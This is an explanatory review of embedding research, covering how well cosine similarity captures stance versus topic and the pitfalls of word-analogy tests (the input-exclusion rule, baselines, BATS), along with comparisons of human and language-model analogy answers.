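*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested whether cosine similarity tracks agreement in political discussions, where people can disagree without using the word "not" and can agree for unrelated reasons. The study used 11 datasets from surveys and online platforms, in which 1,462 participants wrote their own views on topics including abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage, then rated or voted on other statements.

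For the platforms with agree-or-disagree votes, Blair and colleagues computed the similarity between each participant's text and every statement that person voted on, then divided the pairs into fifths by similarity. The approval rate rose with each more similar fifth in all four models they tested. Participants approved of the most similar statements about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than of the least similar ones.

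This could mean that the embeddings reflect people's opinions, or that people who agree tend to raise the same issues in the same words. To separate these explanations, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 875 participants' statements in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion.

One participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has "no place in politics". A version that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" had a similarity of 0.87 to the original in sentence-T5-XL, the model that did best in the tests. A rewording about keeping legislation free of religious influence scored only 0.82. The rewording leaves out the demand that the thing be legal, but it is clearly closer to the participant's view than the reversed version.

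The table shows how often each model ranked the right statement higher. For the real votes, this is the statement the participant preferred. Guessing would get half right. The last column gives the results after Blair and colleagues trained the models on similar rewritten statements about other issues:

| Model | Real votes | Rewritten statements | Rewritten statements, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
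| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

BGE-large ranked the reversed opinion above the reworded one 94 percent of the time. Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent success on real votes comes almost entirely from features such as wording and style that happen to correlate with opinion. That conclusion is too strong, because the test shows that wording can outweigh stance, but not how much stance contributes when the wording isn't chosen to favor the opposite opinion. Suppose stance gives the reworded statement an advantage of 0.03 in cosine and wording gives the reversed one 0.08. The reversed statement wins by 0.05, as in the example about religion. But in ordinary voting, neither statement copies the participant's words. If wording then made a difference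 of only 0.01, stance would decide the ranking.

Still, the results on real votes are modest and vary a lot by dataset. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large predicted 79.6 percent of preferences in one abortion survey but only 50.0 percent, no better than guessing, in a discussion of Canadian electoral reform. Training on rewritten statements raised the four models' average on real votes by only 0.8 to 3.4 points. Some of the remaining errors occur because participants wrote too little to show what they would think of other statements.

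### Information that cosine similarity underweights

Retraining can't show whether the original embeddings already contained the missing information, because it changes the model and may teach it something new. Fixes that change only how the original embeddings are compared provide better evidence.

Cao's repair is of this kind. It re-weights the embeddings without modifying the model, and Cao reports significantly better handling of negation. A made-up example shows how re-weighting can work. Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding depend on topic and wording, and the third is positive for an affirmed claim and negative for a denied one:

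- reference: (3, 0, 1)
- negation: (3, 0, −1)
- paraphrase: (2, 2, 1)

The cosine similarity to the reference is 0.80 for the negation and 0.74 for the paraphrase, so the negation scores as more similar. Doubling the third number in every vector changes the similarities to 0.38 and 0.80, which puts the paraphrase well ahead. The original vectors already contained the information needed to distinguish the two, but cosine similarity gave it too little weight. But after the doubling, a document that disputes the reference would score 0.38 instead of 0.80, and a search for everything on the topic might miss it.

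In a more flexible version, Blair and colleagues kept sentence-T5-XL fixed and, for each topic, used participants' votes to learn a linear map from its embeddings to 20 numbers. Distances between the mapped vectors predicted 77.6 percent of preferences among participants whose votes were not used to fit the map, compared with 65.2 percent for plain cosine similarity. Some of this gain may come from learning which statements are popular with everyone, because all participants in the three surveys rated the same pool of five to ten statements.

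Popularity is less likely to explain the other result. The same maps got 81.1 percent of the rewritten statements right, even though Blair and colleagues had fitted them only to real votes. A linear map can't add information about a new sentence beyond what the sentence's embedding contains, so the embeddings must have held a good deal of information about stance.

SONAR provides a different kind of evidence because its decoder converts embeddings back into text. Kersting and colleagues embedded one sentence describing a restaurant's food as terrible and its service as slow, and another praising both. The decoded sentences kept the original opinions, so those opinions must have been recoverable from the vectors.

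Re-weighting does not always recover the property a researcher is looking for. It barely helped with Opitz and Michail's comparisons of lengths and masses. Stance seems easier to recover from the embeddings than numerical size, at least with linear methods.

### Survey answers within a narrow range

Opposite opinions can have such similar embeddings that the differences in cosine similarity look like noise. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) used embeddings to convert written survey answers into ratings from 1 to 5 by comparing each answer with five reference answers, called anchors, ranging from most negative to most positive. An answer's similarities to the five anchors typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.10.

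For example, one person who was asked how likely they were to do something answered "Maybe" and added that it depended on what was available. The answer's similarities to the five anchors ranged from 0.812 to 0.895. The highest was to the anchor for 3, the correct rating. But the second-highest was to the anchor for 1, not to one for a neighbouring rating, so similarity did not decrease steadily with distance from the correct rating.

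Wording partly explains the narrow range. In the first version, the anchors were formal sentences such as "I am very dissatisfied" and "I am very satisfied", which share most of their words. Vera Pichardo replaced them with livelier descriptions in more varied language, and the typical range widened from about 0.05 to 0.09. In a pilot with 17 answers, the share of correct ratings rose from 53 to 82 percent. Putting the survey question in front of every anchor had the opposite effect, because it added the same words to all five. In a test with 69 answers, it lowered accuracy from 61 to 54 percent.

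The narrow range still contains useful information. Vera Pichardo rescaled each answer's five similarities to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the ratings, giving much more weight to the closest anchors. The result matched the expected rating for 65 to 67 percent of the 69 answers and was within one point for 91 percent. Because the expected ratings were spread evenly over the scale, always choosing 3 would match about 20 percent of them and be within one point of about 60 percent.

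The method works because all five anchors are about the same topic. The shared topic raises all five cosines, so the differences between them have more to do with opinion. A single cosine of 0.85 between an answer and the "very satisfied" anchor would mean little, because the same answer might score 0.83 with "very dissatisfied".

### When similarity of topic is enough

A defender of embeddings can reply that a high similarity score for two opposing statements about abortion is correct, because the statements have much more in common with each other than with a recipe for soup. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* makes the related point that what counts as similar depends on what a model's developers trained it to do, so no single model is best for every purpose.

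This is a good reply when the research question is about topics. Someone collecting documents on a policy usually wants both those that support it and those that oppose it. A historian sorting letters by subject, or a researcher checking whether a conversation has changed topic, can also use ordinary cosine similarity without worrying much about negation.

Cosine similarity can mislead researchers who use it to measure agreement, consensus or polarisation. If two groups argue about immigration in increasingly similar terms, their texts may move closer together while their opinions move apart. It can also mislead when used to detect contradictions or to check that an edited instruction still requires the same action. One of Frias's examples changes "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two instructions have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

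Because embeddings can score opposite statements as similar, there is also a limit to what Kong and colleagues can infer from conversations whose embeddings stop changing. The speakers have probably stayed on the same subject, but they could still be changing their minds about it. Detecting that requires a measure tested on pairs of statements that make opposite claims about the same topic, or a reader who judges the claims directly. Language models can do some of this reading. On Vera Pichardo's 69 survey answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the expected rating 87 percent of the time and GPT-4o 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for the embeddings.

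## King, queen and the words the analogy test excludes

In static word vectors, king − man + woman lands near queen, which is the most famous evidence that embeddings encode relations between words. But the usual test excludes "king", "man" and "woman" from the search for the nearest word. Without that rule, the nearest word is usually one of those three.

### The word2vec test

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the training methods behind word2vec and a large set of analogy questions. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", they computed biggest − big + small (B − A + C) and searched the vocabulary for the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the result. They mention in a parenthesis that they discarded the question words during the search.

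The collection now known as the Google analogy test set uses 14 handwritten lists of word pairs, and each question combines two pairs from the same list. For example, a list of 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. The set has 8,869 questions about facts and family terms and 10,675 about grammar. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is marked wrong.

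Word2vec's skip-gram model, with vectors of 640 numbers, answered 55 percent of the first group and 59 percent of the second correctly. An older neural language model with vectors of the same size scored 9 and 36 percent. Random guesses from tens of thousands of words would almost never be right, so chance can't explain these scores. A simpler strategy, such as picking a nearby word, might explain them, because related words tend to have vectors that are close together.

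### Closeness and direction

If all the vectors have length 1, the cosine between a candidate D and the prediction is

cos(D, B − A + C) = [cos(D, B) − cos(D, A) + cos(D, C)] / ‖B − A + C‖

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the search ranks words by cos(D, B) − cos(D, A) + cos(D, C). Levy and Goldberg (2014) point out in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* that the winner is a word similar to B and C and different from A.

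One large term can decide the result. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", using vectors built from word counts:

| | Mosul | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with England (added) | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Cosine with London (subtracted) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Cosine with Baghdad (added) | 0.244 | 0.206 |
| Score | 0.244 | 0.217 |

Mosul scores highest because it is so similar to Baghdad, although Iraq is more similar to England. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying the cosines with B and C and dividing by the cosine with A, which makes small differences count for more. Iraq then scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236. On the Google questions, this method raised the accuracy of their word2vec vectors from 62.7 to 66.7 percent.

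A different score compares the two offsets directly:

cos(B − A, D − C)

The score is 1 when the step from C to D points the same way as the step from A to B, however long the steps are. This is closer to what people mean by parallel relations, but using it with the same word2vec vectors gave the right answer to only 14.5 percent of the Google questions. Levy and Goldberg explain that a search for man, woman and king is likely to find feminine words, but not necessarily royal ones, because the score ignores how far D is from C.

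The direction score works better than the closeness score when the candidates are already related. In a test where the program only had to rank given word pairs by how well they fit a relation, the direction score reached 44.8 percent and the closeness score 38.5 percent. A report of analogy accuracy therefore has to specify which score it used.

### How king can beat queen

Suppose four words have vectors of two numbers: man (1, 0), woman (1, 0.3), king (3, 1) and queen (3, 1.8). The prediction is woman − man + king = (3, 1.3), which points 23.4 degrees above the horizontal axis.

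| Word | Direction | Angle from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| king | 18.4° | 5.0° |
| woman | 16.7° | 6.7° |
| queen | 31.0° | 7.5° |
| man | 0° | 23.4° |

Adding the man-to-woman offset to king gives a point nearest to king, then woman, then queen. The program returns queen only because it excludes king and woman. The offsets are (0, 0.3) from man to woman and (0, 0.8) from king to queen, so they point in the same direction and the direction score is a perfect 1. But the first offset is shorter, so adding it to king doesn't reach queen.

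The result also depends on the vectors' lengths. If we first rescale all four vectors to length 1, the prediction points at 33.7 degrees and queen is nearest even without the exclusion. Mikolov and colleagues rescaled their vectors this way in their experiments, according to Levy and Goldberg.

Rescaling doesn't always help. With vectors of length 1, D beats C only if

[cos(D, B) − cos(D, A)] − [cos(C, B) − cos(C, A)] > 1 − cos(D, C)

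The search returns queen instead of king only if queen's cosine with woman minus its cosine with man exceeds the same difference for king by more than the cosine distance between king and queen. Suppose queen has a cosine of 0.30 with woman and 0.15 with man, while king has 0.15 with woman and 0.25 with man. Queen's difference is then larger than king's by 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25. If king and queen have a cosine of 0.65, the distance between them is 0.35, so the search returns king.

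### Baselines that ignore the relation

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much of the success on the Google questions depends on the offset. One baseline drops A and picks the word closest to B + C. The other drops both A and B and picks the nearest neighbour of C. All methods skip the three input words. With word2vec vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia, the average accuracies over the 14 kinds of question were:

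| Method | Words it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to B − A + C | A, B and C | 0.60 |
| Nearest to B + C | B and C | 0.31 |
| Nearest to C | C | 0.24 |

So a program given no information about the relation gets 24 percent of the answers right, and one given only half of the example pair gets 31 percent. The correct word in those cases can be close to C and also have a regular offset from it, but a correct answer isn't evidence for a regular offset if the program would have found it without one.

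Plurals are the clearest case, since the nearest neighbour of a singular noun was its plural 70 percent of the time. Even when Linzen subtracted the offset from C instead of adding it, which should lead away from the plural, the answer was right 45 percent of the time. But the baselines did poorly on superlatives, so success there is better evidence that the offset matters.

When Linzen allowed the input words as answers, the nearest word to B − A + C was C in 93 percent of cases and B in another 5 percent. The correct word was therefore nearest in at most about 2 percent of cases, not counting any questions whose answer is one of the inputs.

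Linzen also reversed the questions. If the step from "Athens" to "Greece" matches the step from another capital to its country, the reverse steps must match equally well, so a measure of regular offsets should give the same result in both directions. Accuracy instead fell by 11 points on average. It fell much further in some categories, from 0.90 to 0.53 for the best-known capitals and from 0.69 to 0.17 for American cities and states. Across categories, accuracy changed more where the nearest-neighbour baseline changed more, with a correlation of 0.72.

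The offset between a city and its state cannot be the same for every pair. If California − Sacramento equalled California − Fresno, Sacramento and Fresno would have the same vector. When the question is reversed to go from state to city, many Californian cities are also reasonable answers, but the test counts only one as correct.

The vectors with the lowest overall score can give the best evidence of regular offsets when scores are compared with a baseline. Linzen trained three sets of vectors that differed mainly in how many surrounding words counted as context. The set with the narrowest context had the lowest accuracy, 0.53, but it beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by the largest margin, 0.42.

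### The Bigger Analogy Test Set

The Google questions cover few kinds of relation, and mostly easy ones. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which makes 98,000 questions. Ten relations belong to each of four groups:

- inflection, such as student and students or strong and stronger
- derivation, such as home and homeless or create and recreate
- encyclopedic knowledge, such as Athens and Greece or dog and bark
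- lexicographic relations, such as sofa and couch (synonyms) or up and down (opposites)

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, ran the offset method on BATS with GloVe vectors rescaled to length 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the exclusion rule:

| Group | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
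| Inflection | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Derivation | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.3 | 10.8 |
| Lexicographic | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| All | 26.1 | 6.0 |

When a program is allowed to answer with the analogy's input words, it loses about three quarters of its correct answers. But excluding those words makes some analogies impossible to solve. In "snow is to white as sugar is to white", for example, the correct answer is one of the inputs.

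Allowing the inputs lowers accuracy much less if an answer counts as correct when it is among the five nearest words. Accuracy is then 44.2 percent with the inputs excluded and 43.0 percent with them allowed. The right word often ranks just behind the inputs, which are close to the prediction for a reason unrelated to the analogy, so the exclusion alone doesn't produce the test's successes. But the offset is usually too short to bring the prediction closer to the right word than to C, contrary to the parallelogram picture.

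Rogers and colleagues then grouped the questions by how similar C and D are. With the inputs excluded, the accuracies for some of the groups were:

| Cosine similarity of C and D | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 1.3% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7.1% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 17.3% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 56.2% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 85.5% |

The method almost always fails when the answer is far from C and almost always succeeds when it is close. Word2vec vectors showed the same pattern. No set of vectors can put every word close to all its related words, so Rogers and colleagues argue that the score mostly reflects which relations happen to connect neighbours.

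The rise in accuracy with similarity doesn't by itself prove that distance affects accuracy, because the kinds of relation in the table aren't spread evenly across levels of similarity. Inflected forms of a word are usually close together, and their offsets may also be more regular than those of synonyms. If they are, the same pattern would appear even if distance had no effect of its own.

In a smaller example, Rogers and colleagues asked for the word that relates to "marry" as "reapply" relates to "apply", and repeated the question with nine other verbs and their "re-" forms. Only "apply" gave "remarry". "Tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", "acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", and several pairs gave "marries" or "marrying". The distance between "marry" and "remarry" was the same each time, so the offsets between the other verbs and their "re-" forms must differ. The margins were small,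 however. With "tell", "betrothed" had a similarity of 0.51 to the prediction and "remarry" had 0.49.

### Why some offsets are regular

Still, static word vectors contain regular offsets for some relations. In Linzen's experiments, the offset method beat the baselines in every category, by a wide margin in some. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, in *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), compared the directions of offsets without searching for a nearest word, so the exclusion rule could not affect their results. They found a weak regularity. Offsets for the same relation were closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but they were more parallel than the offsets of mismatched pairs.

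Word counts can explain where it comes from. Imagine a long vector for each word, with one entry per context word c. The entry is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often c occurs near the word w than it does in general:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(c | w) / P(c) ]

Subtracting the entry for "man" from the entry for "woman" cancels P(c):

PMI(woman, c) − PMI(man, c) = log [ P(c | woman) / P(c | man) ]

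Suppose "she" is eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", and eight times as common near "queen" as near "king". Both offsets have log 8 in the entry for "she". "Crown" may be much more common near the royal words, but its entry is 0 in both offsets if it is equally common near "king" and "queen" and equally rare near "man" and "woman". If the ratios match for every context word, the four vectors form an exact parallelogram.

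Word2vec produces much shorter vectors, but its training is close to factorising a table of this kind, which tends to preserve such patterns. To test this, Levy and Goldberg answered the Google questions with the long count vectors themselves, after setting negative entries to zero. With the multiplied score, the count vectors got 68.2 percent right and word2vec got 66.7 percent. They conclude that the training preserves regularities already present in the counts rather than creating new ones. With the usual sum of cosines, however, the count vectors got only 45.1 percent right.

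The same explanation predicts which relations should work. "Walk" often follows "will", whereas "walking" often follows forms of "be", and most other verbs fit the same pattern. "Remarry" and "reapply" both describe doing something again, but there is no reason for their contexts to differ from those of "marry" and "apply" in the same proportions. Words with several senses add irregularities. Rogers and colleagues point out that "queen" is also the name of a band, a sense with no counterpart for "king".

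The vectors may contain a relation even when a simple offset fails to find it. Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, a method that learns from many example pairs what the answers have in common, such as being words for women. It then picks a word that fits this class and is similar to C. LRCos got 44.3 percent of the BATS questions right with the inputs excluded and 44.7 percent with them allowed, so the vectors did contain information that a program could use without the exclusion rule. Like the offset method, LRCos did much better when C and D were close together.

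The result of a parallelogram test depends on more than the offsets between vectors, and a failure doesn't show that the vectors lack a relation. For example, the rescalings described by Carrington and colleagues preserve every exact parallelogram but can change which word is nearest.

### Language model embeddings on the same questions

In *Word Embeddings Revisited*, Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024) compared six models on BATS. OpenAI's ada-002, the predecessor of text-embedding-3, and Google's PaLM Gecko are large embedding models. LLaMA2 is an ordinary language model. SBERT, Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and LASER are smaller sentence encoders.

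They embedded about 80,000 words from WordNet, a lexical database, and computed all 6.4 billion cosines between them, counting each pair in both orders. Random pairs of words had higher cosines in ada-002 and LLaMA2 than in the other four models. Even so, ada-002, along with PaLM Gecko and SBERT, separated the related pairs in BATS from random pairs most clearly. USE, LLaMA2 and LASER had trouble telling pairs related in meaning from random ones.

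*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 13 models, including word2vec and GloVe. For nine of these models, the table shows the percentage of BATS questions that the offset method answered correctly. The last column shows the average for a baseline that picks C's nearest neighbour. Both studies excluded the input words as answers.

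| Model | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic | All | Nearest to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 41.2 | 13.5 |
| PaLM Gecko | 74.3 | 60.9 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 39.8 | 12.3 |
| GloVe | 72.0 | 35.1 | 26.2 | 6.0 | 34.8 | 16.1 |
| word2vec | 77.5 | 31.9 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| SBERT | 46.1 | 39.3 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 24.3 | 14.1 |
| LASER | 43.1 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 7.6 |
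| USE | 39.7 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 10.7 |
| LLaMA2 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 14.5 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA3 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

Mahajan and colleagues say the baseline picks the word nearest to the second word of the question, which would be B. But in an inflection question, B is a form of a word unrelated to the answer, so the baseline's score of 39.4 percent for word2vec on inflection makes sense only if it used C.

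Ada-002 and PaLM Gecko did best overall, well above the baseline, but their advantage over the older vectors was narrow. Ada-002 led word2vec by 8.9 points on average, and the whole lead came from derivation. On inflection, ada-002 was slightly behind. On encyclopedic relations, GloVe got more than twice as many right as either ada-002 or PaLM Gecko.

Spelling could explain why derivation stands out. Word2vec treats "home" and "homeless" as two unrelated units, and Mikolov and colleagues note that their models receive no information about word structure. Modern models split many words into fragments, so related forms can share part of their input. A program that only copied the change in spelling, such as adding "-less" or "re-", would answer many derivation questions without using the words' meanings. Comparing the new models with such a program would show how much of their lead depends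 on spelling.

Adding the offset barely changes accuracy on synonyms, opposites and the other lexicographic relations. Ada-002 scored 9.7 percent with the offset and 9.0 percent with the nearest neighbour of C, while word2vec scored 6.2 and 6.6 percent. There is little reason to expect synonyms to share an offset. If adding it to "sofa" gave "couch", adding it to "couch" should give "sofa", which is possible only if the offset is zero.

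The comparison with word2vec and GloVe isn't quite fair to the newer models. Mahajan and colleagues found only about 50,000 of the WordNet words in word2vec and 60,000 in GloVe, so the search over those older models included fewer possible wrong answers. Such differences can matter a good deal. GloVe scored 34.8 percent in their test but 26.1 percent in the experiments by Rogers and colleagues.

### Single words in models built for longer texts

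Four ordinary language models, LLaMA3, Mistral, OLMo and OpenELM, did worse with the offset than with the nearest neighbour of C in all four groups of relations. So did SimCSE, a sentence encoder with contrastive training.

LLaMA3 probably did worse than word2vec on plurals because of how Mahajan and colleagues obtained its vectors, not because it represents plurals less well. They entered each word on its own and used the model's final hidden state, averaging over the fragments if there were several. Ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token from their final hidden states, and almost anything could follow a single word with no context. The vector may therefore contain little about the word's meaning in a form that cosine similarity can detect.

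Anisotropy could make this worse. Mahajan and colleagues found that random pairs of words had high cosine similarities in most of the language models. Subtracting the average embedding brought the mean similarity close to zero for ada-002 and PaLM Gecko, but only reduced it for models such as LLaMA and Mistral. A few dominant directions may therefore have influenced the search for the nearest word. The analogy scores don't measure the effect of removing those directions or of using hidden states from earlier layers.

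Dedicated embedding models can also have trouble with words presented alone. The short instructions that raised similarity scores in *One Word Is Not Enough* might help with analogies too. USE scored 45.0 percent with LRCos and 17.4 percent with the offset method, while SBERT scored 48.7 and 24.3 percent. Their vectors for single words evidently contain useful information, much of which simple arithmetic doesn't recover.

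The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, and ada-002 is older, so the scores don't show how text-embedding-3, EmbeddingGemma 2 or other current embedding models would perform. A test of those models should report the nearest-neighbour baseline, the result when the input words are allowed as answers, and the effect of putting an instruction before each word.

### Analogies between whole sentences

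Testing sentences would suit embedding models better, but "sentence analogy" can mean something quite different. Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2023), in *ANALOGICAL*, tested eight language models of the BERT generation on 13 datasets, ranging from word pairs to proverbs matched with stories that illustrate them. They computed the distance between the two texts in each pair and expected it to be small for analogous texts, such as "I can speak two languages" and "I am bilingual". They report that the models had more trouble with the longer and more abstract kinds of text.

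This is a version of the cosine check. It compares only two texts, and a parallelogram needs four so that their offsets can be compared. Good results would show that the model places texts with related meanings close together, but not that it represents a relation as a consistent direction.

A real parallelogram test for sentences needs four of them, and it is easy to build one that even a trivial model passes. Take "the man spoke", "the king spoke", "the man slept" and "the king slept". Suppose a model assigns each word a random vector and represents a sentence by the average of its words. Writing t, m, k, s and l for the vectors of "the", "man", "king", "spoke" and "slept", we get

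(t + k + s)/3 − (t + m + s)/3 + (t + m + l)/3 = (t + k + l)/3

The right-hand side is exactly the vector for "the king slept", so the parallelogram is perfect even though the vectors are random and contain no information about meaning. A word average is therefore the obvious baseline for a sentence test, which needs examples where that baseline fails, such as sentences that express the same relation in entirely different words.

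## Human and LLM analogies compared with the parallelogram

*A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973) proposed the parallelogram as a theory of how people complete analogies, long before anyone tried it on word2vec. In this theory, concepts have positions in a mental space, and people complete an analogy by taking the step from A to B and repeating it from C. If the theory is right, the answers people choose should lie near B − A + C, whether or not they are the standard correct answers. Later researchers tested this idea with word vectors learned from text, and in 2026 extended the test to answers written by language models.

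### Choosing among mammals

Rumelhart and Abrahamson took the animals' positions from the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different the animals were in each pair of 30 common mammals. Multidimensional scaling turned these ratings into a three-dimensional map, whose axes seemed to correspond to size, ferocity and resemblance to humans.

For each problem, Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew three mammals at random and computed the ideal point, B − A + C. An animal rarely sits exactly at that point, so they offered four answers at increasing distances from it. One problem was "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", with chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep as the options. They list cow as the solution. A pig is much bigger than a rat, so the answer should be bigger than a goat, even though sheep are more like goats.

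Thirty-five students ranked the answers to 30 such problems. They put the animal nearest the ideal point first 70.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent, and the furthest animal first 4.3 percent of the time. A simple formula described these choices well. If dᵢ is an answer's distance from the ideal point, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(−αdᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−αdⱼ)

Rumelhart and Abrahamson estimated α at 2.9, which means that moving an answer half a unit further away cuts its chances of being chosen, relative to the others, to about a quarter. One unit on the map is roughly the distance between a deer and an elephant. The predicted and observed numbers of first choices had a correlation of 0.933, but they estimated α from the same data.

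Rumelhart and Abrahamson's second experiment was a stricter test. "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" have almost the same ideal point, so students who see the same four options should make similar choices. For 12 such pairs of problems, the choices were similar but not identical. The total chi-squared statistic, which grows with the difference between two sets of choices, was 109.7, compared with about 60 expected by chance. They write that leaving out the two largest differences reduces it to 84.0, but by their table it falls to 70.5. That is within the range of chance, but leaving out the worst cases after seeing them would make any theory fit better. The ideal point seems to explain most of the choices, with some exceptions where the particular animals in the question mattered.

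In a third experiment, 25 students learned about three invented animals only from analogies, such as "sheep is to cat as bof is to bear". They then rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones. For the bof, which the researchers had placed between an elephant and a camel, the ratings correlated at 0.95 with the distances on the map. Five students described the bof as the size of a camel.

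These are impressive results for one narrow set of concepts. Rumelhart and Abrahamson didn't consider the model general, and they asked where the word "animal" itself would go on such a map. They also didn't compare the parallelogram with a simpler rule, such as choosing the animal nearest to C.

### Predicting what people write

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, compared the parallelogram's predictions with people's answers to open-ended analogy questions about ordinary words. They collected about 30 answers to each of more than 800 problems, such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?". On average, only about half of the people gave the most common answer to a problem, so there was a range of answers to predict. The target was every answer that more than one person gave, whereas Linzen's baselines for the Google questions had a single correct word as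 their target.

Peterson and colleagues ranked the entire vocabularies of word2vec and GloVe by three rules. The first ranked words by closeness to B − A + C, and the second by closeness to C alone. The third, a nearest-neighbour rule that Sadler and Shoben proposed in 1993, ranked words by closeness to C if A was closer to B than to C, and by closeness to B otherwise.

When the two rules ranked a human answer differently, closeness to C ranked it better than the parallelogram did in 57 percent of cases in GloVe and 54 percent in word2vec. These differences are small, but with this many answers they are unlikely to be due to chance. For the most common answer to each problem, the parallelogram had a slightly better median rank, though the difference was not significant.

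Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that people who are rushed or confused may simply write down something related to C. They therefore ran a second experiment in which people rated, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The parallelogram's success depended heavily on the type of relation. The cosine between the two offsets predicted the ratings best for relations like that between a farmer and a tractor, but failed completely for similar words, opposites, and pairs like "harmony" and "discordant", where the second word describes something the first is not.

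### Ratings that depend on the order

Peterson and colleagues then tested properties that any distance must have. The cosine between B − A and D − C is the same whichever pair comes first, so swapping the pairs should not change how similar people find them. About 50 people rated each of 500 comparisons in each order:

| First pair | Second pair | Rating in this order | Rating in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
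| angry, smile | exhausted, run | 4.76 | 2.36 |
| hairdresser, comb | pitcher, baseball | 6.10 | 4.84 |
| narrative, epilogue | animal, pig | 2.80 | 3.84 |

The order of the word pairs made a significant difference in 75 of the 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. This is probably because the first pair suggests how to read the second. After "angry, smile", people may think that an exhausted person doesn't want to run. If "exhausted, run" comes first, they may think that running makes a person exhausted, a relation that doesn't fit "angry, smile" because smiling doesn't make people angry.

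The last experiment tested the triangle inequality. On average, people rated the analogy between "nurse, patient" and "mother, baby" 5.55, and the one between "mother, baby" and "frog, tadpole" 6.35. But they rated the one between "nurse, patient" and "frog, tadpole" only 2.45. A mother looks after her baby as a nurse looks after a patient, and the baby grows up to be like its mother, as a tadpole becomes a frog. The offset from "mother" to "baby" can't be close to the offsets of both other pairs if those two offsets are far apart.

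To test this numerically, Peterson and colleagues rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity equals e to the power of minus the distance. The three distances are then 0.28, 0.11 and 1.42, so the third is more than three times the sum of the first two. Nine of the 12 sets of pairs they had written for this purpose violated the triangle inequality significantly.

How much the ratings violate the triangle inequality depends on the formula we assume for converting them. If we treat the rescaled ratings as cosines instead, the angles are 41, 27 and 76 degrees, and the largest exceeds the sum of the other two by only 8 degrees. The order effects are better evidence because they don't require this conversion.

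Both experiments are evidence against models that give each word one fixed vector and each pair one offset. Peterson and colleagues leave open whether a parallelogram could work with vectors that change with context, as a language model's hidden states do.

### Producing analogies and judging them

Coming up with a good analogy is a different task from recognising one. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tried to distinguish what brings a match to mind from what makes it seem sound. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, describe a model of this difference in which superficial similarity matters more when people retrieve something from memory, and shared structure when they compare two things in front of them.

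Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, applied this distinction to Peterson and colleagues' results. The parallelogram might predict people's answers poorly because people often fail to think of good ones. If so, it could still describe what makes an analogy good, and should better fit answers from another source, such as a language model.

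Liu and colleagues gave 846 of the earlier problems to six language models: GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model answered each problem 40 times, in four phrasings. The researchers then recruited 390 people to rate the human and model answers to 588 of the problems, and excluded 13 percent of these raters for failing attention checks. Each remaining rater scored about 100 completed analogies from 1 to 7 on how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B.

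People slightly preferred the models' answers. GPT-5-mini had the largest average advantage, at 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, and the smaller Qwen3 model had none. Some of the models' best answers did not appear in the human sample. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the highest-rated human answer was "chaos", rated 5.62, while models suggested "shock", rated 6.38.

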